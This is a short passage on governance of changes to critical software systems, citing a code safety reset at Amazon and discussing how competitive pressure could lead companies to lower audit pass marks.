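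Some companies already accept delays in changing their most important systems. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon, during which changes to about 335 critical systems needed two reviewers, formal documentation and formal approval. However, the reset did not test whether the reviewers understood the systems.

A halt after a failed audit could cost far more than the audit, and a company racing its competitors would be tempted to lower the pass mark. Bodkin and colleagues consider rules that bind all competitors the strongest protection against this. A single company can at least set the pass mark before it knows which release an audit might delay, and give someone outside the product team the power to enforce it.
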